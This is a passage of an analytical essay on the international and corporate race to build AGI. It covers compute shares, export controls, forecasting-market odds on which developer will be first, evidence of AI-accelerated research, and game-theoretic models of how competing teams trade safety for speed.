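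The true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases account for almost 300,000, and the rest depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records also point to a large flow. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Chinese developers can also rent American chips abroad, which US rules generally permit. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia. The national shares above all exclude this compute from China's total, so they understate how much its leading companies can use.

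### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper argues that American policy over the next few years will decide how close China stays to the United States in AI. In its first scenario, the government stops chip smuggling, cuts off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centres and prevents them from copying American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the government leaves these routes open or loosens export controls. Chinese models stay within a few months of the frontier, and Chinese companies win customers around the world with cheaper products.

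Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends, which would cut its Chinese competitors' access to chips, protect its models from copying and promote American AI abroad. The paper also quotes executives of Chinese laboratories who call the chip shortage their main constraint, but the executives have an interest in persuading Washington to allow more sales.

Independent estimates support the paper's claims about chips. Anthropic puts Huawei's output at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, close to Epoch's figures. Anthropic also cites a study projecting that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if export controls tighten. The ratio is now about seven, based on Epoch's customs data.

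It is less certain that having more chips gives a country a longer lead. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If total American compute grew that fast, China would be about 17 months behind in compute if it had a seventh as much, and 21 months behind if it had an eleventh. Yet the best Chinese models were only about five to nine months behind in the first half of 2026. Chinese developers may therefore have made up most of a year by means other than compute.

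This calculation is crude, since most American compute doesn't go to frontier models and extra compute may bring diminishing returns. It still suggests a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible, but only if the government closes nearly all of those routes at once. Tighter limits on chips alone would probably add only a few months.

### How a follower catches up with less

A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same level of ability with less compute, so once the method is known, more developers can match last year's best models. Anthropic argues that the leader still keeps an advantage, because finding such methods takes many experiments and the leader can run the improved algorithms on more chips. That is plausible for most improvements, though a laboratory short of chips has more reason to look for efficient algorithms.

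Followers can also avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments by reading published research, hearing rumours and studying how a rival's model behaves. Even knowing that something is possible helps them decide where to look. If this saves a lot of money, we would expect followers to spend less on exploration and put a larger share of their budgets into final training runs.

Denain and Wu tested this prediction with figures that two Chinese developers disclosed when they went public. Final runs accounted for about 23 percent of research compute spending at MiniMax, but only 12 percent at Z.ai, close to OpenAI's 10 percent. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on one video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Without that model, it falls to about 12 percent, so the evidence for cheap imitation is weak.

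A more direct method is distillation, in which the follower sends the leader's better model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models this way. American developers forbid the practice, so those who do it on a large scale use fraudulent accounts. Distillation works only on models that the follower can query, and the follower still needs enough chips to train on the answers.

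Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state could already steal a model's weights (its trained parameters). Whoever stole them would have a working model without paying to train it, but would not necessarily have the methods or staff to build the next one.

Developers can legally make similar savings by training an open-weight model further. Anthropic observes that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private, so this option may become more limited.

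Copying outputs, stealing weights and adapting open models all help a developer that is behind catch up with a model someone else has finished, but they don't put it in the lead. They do let it stay in the race at a lower cost, in case the leader stalls.

### Could another country enter?

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Only three came from outside the United States and China, two from the French company Mistral and one from the Saudi oil company Aramco. The largest of the three used about a twentieth as much compute as xAI's Grok-3. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which uses data up to August 2026, still attributes nearly all frontier training compute to the United States and China.

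A group of rich countries, or some Gulf states alone, could afford $38 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre. Time is a bigger problem, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a newcomer that took two years to match today's largest site would then have only about a tenth of the new record.

It would also need American chips, and therefore the US government's permission. That weakens the case for counting it as a separate contender, because a government that can refuse the chips can also set conditions on their use.

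The Gulf states have money and energy but depend entirely on imported chips, and a long conflict around the Strait of Hormuz could interrupt their investments. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts the European Union's share of frontier compute below 5 percent, though it is a bank's chart based on older data. The EU also has the AI developer Mistral and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Britain has a strong research community, but its best-known laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google. India has many software engineers, but Epoch's list includes no independent developer from India, Britain, Japan or South Korea.

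South Korea and Japan matter more as suppliers than as contenders to build AGI. High-bandwidth memory makes up 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips, and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix are among the few companies that can make it well. Japanese companies supply other parts of the chip industry. A government that withheld such products could slow every contender, even without trying to build AGI itself.

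A joint project of the EU, Britain, Japan and South Korea would have the money, the memory chips and the lithography machines. It would still need advanced chip factories, most of which are in Taiwan, and its members would have to agree on who was in charge. If AGI arrives within two or three years, such a project would almost certainly be too late. If progress stalls into the 2030s, the project could become a real contender, especially if it started from a strong open-weight model.

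### Counting models above a threshold

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed that threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2030 are 61 and 528 models, mainly because nobody knows how long investment will keep growing.

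A fixed compute threshold captures more developers each year because training runs keep growing. Grok-3, the largest run when it was released in February 2025, used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a rival then needed 22 percent as much compute to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch expected the largest run to grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a rival would need less than 5 percent of the largest run's compute after one year and about 1 percent after two, which many more organisations could afford.

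A relative threshold rises with the leader's compute. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest, a follower has to increase its compute as fast as the leader does to stay above it. The number of models that qualify then depends on how evenly compute is divided among developers, which has changed slowly. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 such models a year from 2025 to 2028. Epoch's middle projection for 2030 is 11, although its scenarios range from 3 to 56.

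These forecasts count models, and one developer often trains several. The 33 models on Epoch's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. At the same ratio, 14 to 16 models a year would come from five or six developers, which is about how many lead in the compute estimates.

The relative count is the better guide to who might reach AGI first. The fixed count is more useful for estimating how many organisations could build a system that was once at the frontier, but it understates how capable those organisations will be, because better algorithms keep increasing what they can do with a given amount of compute.

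## Forecasts of who will be first, and how they are revised

Only a handful of developers have both the models and the chips to reach AGI first. Their current positions don't determine which of them will get there first, because the leader could run into trouble or a follower could have a good idea.

### From a lead to a chance of being first

Take an illustrative case with two contenders. Developer A leads developer B by three months, so forecasters expect B to reach AGI three months after A. Either could arrive earlier or later than expected. Suppose each arrival date has an error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ months, and that the two errors are independent. The time between the arrivals then averages three months and has a standard deviation of σ√2, because the variances of independent errors add up. B is first whenever that time is negative:

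chance that B is first = Φ(−3 / (σ√2))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If σ is nine months, B is first about 41 percent of the time. If σ is two months, B is first about 14 percent of the time. The effective number of contenders falls from about 1.9 to 1.3, although A's lead is three months in both cases.

The size of the errors matters even more for a distant follower. A developer seven months behind A, about as far back as the best Chinese developers were in early 2026, would beat A 29 percent of the time with the larger errors and less than 1 percent of the time with the smaller ones. So whether such a developer counts as a contender depends on σ as much as on its lag.

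Only errors particular to one developer belong in σ. Suppose AGI needs a kind of memory that nobody has yet built, and this delays everyone by two years. The gap between A's and B's arrival dates stays the same, so A still arrives first. If B alone discovers a better training method, or A's newest data centre opens late, only one date moves and the order can change.

This is why a forecaster can be very unsure when AGI will arrive and still fairly sure who will build it. A standard deviation of nine months for each date could combine a shared error of 8.8 months with a private error of two months, because the squares of the two errors add up to the square of the total. B's chance of being first would then be 14 percent instead of 41.

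Shared difficulty still affects the odds indirectly, because a longer contest gives private luck more time to build up. If private errors accumulate like the steps of a random walk, their standard deviation grows with the square root of the time remaining. A σ of nine months with four years to go becomes four and a half months with one year to go, and B's chance falls from 41 to 32 percent. News that AGI is near therefore raises the current leader's chance of being first, even if it applies equally to everyone.

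A normal curve probably gives long shots too low a chance of being first. It makes very large surprises extremely rare, but a breakthrough could save a follower a year.

### How the wording of a question changes the odds

Two platforms have asked directly which developer will be first. Metaculus, which combines its users' probabilities, opened *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* in August 2025 and will keep it open until the end of 2075. Manifold, where traders bet play money, asks *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* The table gives the odds from both platforms in percent.

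| Developer | Manifold, April 2025 | Manifold, November 2025 | Metaculus, November 2025 | Metaculus, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 31 | 29 | 21.5 | 21.6 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 20 | 24 | 35.2 | 33.1 |
| Anthropic | 16 | 12 | 17.7 | 26.4 |
| Everyone else | 33 | 36 | 25.6 | 18.9 |

The effective number was a little over five on Manifold at both dates. On Metaculus it fell from about 4.5 to 4.2, assuming the options without displayed odds split the remainder equally. The estimate based on compute alone was also 4.5.

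The platforms disagree about the favourite, perhaps partly because their questions are worded differently. A company that built AGI and kept it secret would win on Metaculus, which asks who will "develop" it, but not on Manifold, which asks who will "reveal" it. If nobody has built human-level AGI by 2030, Manifold's market pays out on whoever has made the most progress, so it is partly a bet on who will be ahead at the end of 2029. But in November 2025 Manifold's market had only 60 traders and Metaculus's question had 61 forecasters, so a few people could account for much of the difference. The Information reported that two other Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite.

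Other markets depend on what companies say. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* lists a market that pays out if any company officially announces that it has achieved AGI. The announcement must be explicit, and "near-AGI" does not count. Traders put the chance of such an announcement at 64 percent before 2029 and 73 percent before 2031. This kind of market favors the company most willing to make the claim, which may not be the one with the best system.

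Questions about leaderboards are even less closely related to who will reach AGI first. Good Judgment Open (2026) asks which organisation will rank first on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, on 18 December 2026. A tie goes to the organisation that reached the score earlier. Because first place changed hands so often in the autumn of 2026, the answer could depend on which company happened to release a model that month.

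An earlier question, Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, covered a contest in abstract puzzles. The crowd gave OpenAI a 29 percent chance and "another organization" 28 percent, and the winner was not one of the six developers listed. The forecast was hardly a failure, but the result shows that the winner of a narrow contest need not be a contender for AGI.

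Forecasts by country are scarcer. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* resolves to "yes" if either country announces AGI by the end of 2030, so its 60 percent gives no information about which country would be first. It also had only three traders. The company odds are more useful. In mid-2026, Metaculus' forecasters gave a combined 19 percent chance to everyone outside the top three, which includes all the Chinese developers as well as Meta, xAI and any newcomer.

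Forecasters also expect a company to develop AGI first. In another set of questions, Metaculus forecasters gave an 87 percent chance that the first AGI will come from a for-profit company and an 11 percent chance that it will come from a government project. Yet their median date for a Manhattan- or Apollo-style project to build AGI was February 2028, more than two years before their median date for AGI. These forecasts are compatible if governments pay companies to do the work without taking them over, though different people may have answered the two questions.

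Surveys of AI researchers add little, because they usually ask when AI will match people and not which developer will get there first.

### What R1 and Mythos Preview should have changed

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model only four months earlier, with a preview of o1. R1 was good evidence about the number of capable developers and the length of leads, because few Western forecasters had counted DeepSeek and it had reproduced a new method so quickly. It was weaker evidence about the date of AGI, because it did not advance the frontier much.

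Being quick to copy also doesn't make a developer likely to be first. Three months after R1, Manifold's traders gave a combined 10 percent to the companies that the market did not name, including DeepSeek, and the figure was the same in November. Their caution looks reasonable now, because by April 2026 DeepSeek's V4 was more than six months behind the leading models and other Chinese developers had overtaken it. R1 did not remove the problem that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had described in 2024. According to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, he said that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

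Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, mainly changed the odds among the leaders and added no contender. On Metaculus, Anthropic's chance of being first rose by almost nine percentage points between November 2025 and mid-2026 and passed OpenAI's, while Google's fell by about two. If only Anthropic and OpenAI were competing, that change would raise Anthropic's chance from 45 to 55 percent.

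Under the formula, a revision from 45 to 55 percent requires a gain of about three months on the rival if σ is nine months, but only three weeks if σ is two months. Public scores suggest that Mythos put Anthropic only weeks ahead of OpenAI, so Mythos alone justifies the revision only if private errors are small. Anthropic's revenue was also growing very fast in those months, which may explain some of the revision.

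Mythos should also have made outsiders less certain of everyone's position. In a letter to the British prime minister reported by Inc. Russia (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. An outsider who learns of a lead half a year late may overestimate or underestimate it by more. The companies have some of the same uncertainty about each other, which affects how hard they race.

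Mythos had less effect on estimates of the gap between countries. Just after Mythos was announced, Transformer still put the American lead over China at about seven months.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The best-known scenario of a race to AGI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It tells a month-by-month story in which coding agents greatly accelerate AI research in 2027 and an American company leads throughout. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a summary by one of the scenario's writers, explains that China stays nearly level by stealing the leading model's weights. Meanwhile, the American government draws the country's AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defence contractors. The story therefore comes close to having two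 contenders.

The group's later forecasts give dates but no odds for particular companies. In 2025 its members considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were later. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported in January that the group had moved its forecast for fully autonomous coding to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034. By April, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

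*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives three widely differing medians for the Automated Coder: January 2030 from Lifland, November 2027 from Kokotajlo and January 2029 from Halstead. Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range runs from June 2027 to October 2070. Most of this uncertainty is about how hard the task is, so it would affect all the contenders alike.

Forecast dates moved sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. This milestone is reached when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

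Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which outside evaluators worked inside the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It also reports METR's guess that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

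Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. They then projected the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. In the runs of their model that matched the new figure, the median date was February 2027. A straight-line projection of AI's skill at choosing experiments gave July or September 2027, and a projection from workers' own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028.

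Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report "is missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate needed far more concrete evidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

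This evidence should mainly change the expected date of AGI. It doesn't add any contenders, but it gives companies that are behind less time to catch up by luck, so it modestly favours those already ahead. The effect could be much larger if only one company is accelerating.

When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4, which might mean that Anthropic was pulling away. METR offered two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

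### Would automated research widen a lead?

One argument that a leading company would extend its lead is that it can use its best model for research before anyone else can. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of coding products as saying that GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's "biggest competitive advantage" before its release and had moved some plans forward by six months. A better model also earns more money, which buys more chips to develop the next one. Todd (2026) points to this loop in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and estimates that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

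But a speed-up for the leader does not necessarily lengthen its lead in months. Suppose A is three months ahead of B when it builds a model that doubles the pace of research, and keeps it private for three months. In that time A makes progress that would have taken six months at the old pace, while B makes three months' worth, so the gap grows from three months' worth of progress to six. If A then releases the model and B uses it to double its own pace, B needs three months to reach the point A has reached, so the lead in months is unchanged. If A never releases the model and B cannot build an equivalent, B needs six months, so the lead has doubled.

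A lead measured in months grows when the leader has something the follower cannot get even after reaching the same level, such as more chips or a secret method. The lead shrinks when the follower benefits from the leader's tools before building its own.

So far the leading companies seem to be accelerating together. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that xAI and Microsoft are also pursuing automated development. In November, a year after Anthropic's acceleration began, GPT-6.2 Astra still matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's released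 models had not pulled ahead of OpenAI's, though either company could have a much better unreleased model.

The opposing argument is that methods and skills spread too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones. It attributes the difference to distillation, theft and other shortcuts open to followers, including picking up ideas at parties in San Francisco.

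Much of this depends on whether and when the leader releases its models. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. Automated research gives companies more reason to hold models back, because a private model that speeds up research may be worth more than the revenue from selling access to it. The American think tank IFP warns that this could create a growing gap between the models a company uses internally and those the public can use.

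Anthropic's secrecy about its own speed-up also suggests that the knowledge behind it could spread. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern would make little sense if the speed-up came only from Anthropic's chips, although he also gave commercial sensitivity as a reason. The knowledge could also spread through theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher, and maybe the weights.

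The strength of either argument depends on how much of the research AI can take over. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed on this, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), and tests since then have given conflicting results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, even with thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks showed acceleration up to August 2026, but Epoch's independent benchmarks did not.

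METR's interviews fit a middle position, in which AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers and rarely makes important contributions on its own. While that lasts, the best ideas come from people, who change employers and talk to their friends, so companies that are behind can expect to learn many of those ideas within months. If AI starts to supply the ideas too, the company with the best private model and the most chips will probably find them first, and its rivals may see only the finished product.

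## Race models in which teams choose how safe to be

A developer with a realistic chance of building AGI first might improve its odds by skipping precautions. Researchers use game theory to work out when this would benefit the developer and whether extra rivals make it more tempting. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In most of these models, an additional team makes disaster more likely, but the increase is sometimes small, and in one case the risk falls.

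### The 2013 model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

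Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to a losing team, where e is the losing team's enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

μ determines how much a team can gain by being reckless. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 1, this lets the weakest possible team match the strongest possible team that takes full precautions. If μ is 4, it closes only a quarter of the gap between them.

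In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Every team therefore faces the same decision and chooses the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Armstrong and colleagues thought this lack of information was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so the gain is ε/μ times the difference, es. But if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

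es/μ = 1/n, and therefore s = μ/(en)

This holds when μ is below en, and the risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en). If μ is larger, every team chooses full safety and the risk is zero.

The number of teams matters here only because it changes the loss from cutting corners. A team with four equal rivals wins one time in five, so it suffers from its own corner-cutting less often than a team with one rival, but gains just as much from it. With e = 1 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50 to 80 percent.

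If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams take more precautions than weak ones, and the most capable team still wins. Averaged over the winner's possible capabilities, the risk is:

- 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1
- (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise

If all capabilities are public, the result depends on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to go below s − Δ, so winning would be worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team has no reason to undercut the leader once these are equal, which gives the leader a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1. The risk is then:

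- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e
- 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise

Extra teams raise this risk because they narrow the gap between the top two teams, which averages μ/(n + 1). The table gives the risk of disaster, in percent, for some values of e and μ.

| e | μ | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50 | 67 | 67 |
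| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 56 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 60 | 72 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4.7 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4.0 | 27 |

Nobody knows the real values of e and μ, so these percentages are useful for comparing situations but not for estimating the danger from AGI. Enmity and the importance of capability often matter more than the number of teams. With private information, five teams at μ = 4 are far safer than two teams at μ = 1.

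### When more teams lower the risk

The exception is in the private-information column. With e = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent at μ = 1, but lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 percent at μ = 4.

Armstrong and colleagues explain that only teams with low capability take risks when information is private, and that the best of many teams is unlikely to have low capability. But extra rivals also make a team of any given capability more willing to take risks. At e = 0.5, a team with one rival takes risks only if its capability is below 1.5, while a team with four rivals does so at any capability below 3.

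With μ = 4, both teams in a two-team race fall below 1.5 about 14 percent of the time. All five teams in the larger race fall below 3 about 24 percent of the time, so the winner cuts corners more often with five teams. But it usually does so to a lesser degree, because the best of five weak teams tends to be near the top of the risky range. When the winner cuts corners, the average chance of disaster is 17 percent with five teams and 33 percent with two. Multiplying these averages by how often the winner cuts corners gives the figures in the table, 4.0 percent for five teams and 4.7 percent for two.

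The benefit here is less than one percentage point, and it appears only when the risk is already low. Five teams are safer than two once μ is above about 3.8 at this enmity, or above about 7.3 at e = 1. The exception therefore only weakly supports breaking up a large developer. Armstrong and colleagues add that anyone who divided a team would have to ensure that the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

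### What rivals know about each other

In every row of the table, risk is lowest, or tied for lowest, when the teams know nothing. An ignorant team that cuts corners makes its AI more dangerous even when it would have won by a wide margin. A team that knows more can limit its risk-taking to the cases where it is most likely to change the result. If capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to match that rival's willingness to take risks.

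Public information is safer than private information at e = 0.5 and μ = 1, because some teams learn that they are too far apart for corner-cutting to help. As μ grows, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two. Disaster under public information only requires the top two teams to be close, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ, more slowly than the 1/μⁿ chance that every team is weak, which disaster under private information requires.

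This result depends on the highest score always winning, even by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that rule with a probability for two competing states:

chance that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

In this formula, e is the mathematical constant, k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If state 1's k is higher by 0.1, it wins 65 percent of the time when m is 6 and 88 percent of the time when m is 20. If m is zero, each state wins half the time. The 2013 model is the case in which m is infinite.

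When luck matters a lot, cutting safety adds little to a team's chance of winning, so even close rivals stay careful. In an example with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that private information was more dangerous than public information when m was below 6, and less dangerous when m was above 6. Total ignorance was always at least as safe as private information. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that the leading AI laboratories regularly published their results while investing heavily in safety, which the 2013 model would not predict.

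The more private luck there is in forecasts of who will be first, the less decisive the race, and the more likely it is that knowing about rivals makes the race safer. As AGI gets closer, luck has less time to change the order, so disclosure that helped early on could become dangerous just when developers are most tempted to watch each other.

What the leading AI companies know about each other falls somewhere between the private-information and public-information cases, since they can test each other's released models but not the unreleased ones. They also choose what to reveal, whereas teams in the race models have no control over what their rivals learn. A developer has good reason not to disclose its position if it fears that rivals would speed up in response.

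In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, two laboratories each have a private system that can warn them of a catastrophic risk. A laboratory that shares a warning may seem to be exaggerating the risk to slow its rival. Laboratories also set too high a threshold for acting, because they fear falling behind. Better knowledge of the risk may therefore do little good unless rivals can check it.

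### A desperate follower or a close race

With public information in the 2013 model, a large gap is always safer than a small one, because a distant follower can't win. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a team can be more dangerous when it is behind. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology and choose in each period whether to deploy it or wait. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. Knowledge has three levels, and the technology is completely safe at the third.

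Suppose a follower is certain to lose the race if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a 50 percent chance of losing to a rival. A disaster counts as a loss of 1, a rival's victory as a loss of e, and a win as 0. When e is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 from waiting and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 from deploying, so the follower waits. When e is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 from waiting and 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5 from deploying, so it deploys.

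This is roughly why Stafford and colleagues find that a closer race can be either more or less dangerous. If enmity is moderate, or the follower's technology has little chance of working, the follower waits until it catches up before gambling, so a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the technology is good enough, the follower gambles while it is behind. Catching up then lowers the risk, because the follower can achieve the same performance with a version it understands better. Where their model has several equilibria, they consider only the safest, so the risk from real rivals could be higher.

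The best Chinese developers, five to nine months behind in early 2026, probably resemble the follower that waits, because rushing out a weaker model would do little to help them beat an American company to AGI. Theft or distillation could bring them close enough that rushing might work. Stafford and colleagues warn that greater openness, including successful spying, can turn harmless followers into dangerous ones.

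Making the technology safer can also increase the overall risk of disaster. In one example with enmity of 0.3, neither state deploys the most powerful version it can build if that version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If safety research reduces the chance to just under 17 percent, both states start to use it at every stage before full mastery, and the overall risk goes up. Further safety improvements then reduce the risk. With higher enmity, states are willing to use the dangerous version sooner, so safety research is more likely to help.

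Stafford and colleagues also modelled a race among three states. One leader with two followers was safest when enmity was low or the followers' technology was poor. When enmity was high and the followers' technology was good, a three-way tie was safest. These results are more about how far apart the competitors are than how many there are, but Stafford and colleagues suspect that additional actors would raise the risk. Two equal rivals may hold back because each has a good chance of winning later with a safe technology, and that chance shrinks as others join.

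### One unsafe team is enough

The teams in these models reason carefully about their rivals. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), teams instead copy whatever has worked for others, which is why the model is called evolutionary. Each team either follows safety rules or ignores them. A team that ignores them works v times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained. Teams that tie for first share the prize.

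When the prize is close and very large, safe teams receive almost nothing unless every team is safe, in which case each gets 1/N of the prize. An unsafe team shares only with other unsafe teams, so it gets the whole prize if it is alone, half if there is one other, and so on. Adding these up gives H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. After allowing for the faster pace and the risk of a setback, safe behaviour spreads only if:

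1/N > (1 − p)vH, or equivalently p > 1 − 1/(vNH)

With v = 1.5, two teams learn to be safe only if the chance of a setback exceeds 78 percent, and five teams only if it exceeds 94 percent. Yet any number of teams would be better off if they were all safe whenever the chance is above 33 percent. The range in which teams behave unsafely against their common interest therefore grows from 44 percentage points with two teams to 61 with five.

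Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, which then wins. If each team independently had a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe team would be 19 percent with two teams and 41 percent with five. The exception in the 2013 model has the opposite effect, because a larger field there tends to produce a more capable winner, which can be careful and still win. In Han and colleagues' model the teams are equally capable, so a larger field can only make an unsafe winner more likely.

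In this model, the common interest covers only the competing teams. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a setback harms the safe teams too, and the thresholds hardly changed. But a safe team facing an unsafe one has almost nothing to lose there, because it has already lost the prize. If a disaster also harmed people outside the race, safety would be worth choosing at much lower values of p.

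If the prize is far away, profits along the way matter more than finishing first, and safe behaviour usually spreads without outside pressure. Han and colleagues also find cases in which teams would do better by being less cautious. A belief that AGI is near could therefore make developers less careful, even if the number of contenders stayed the same.

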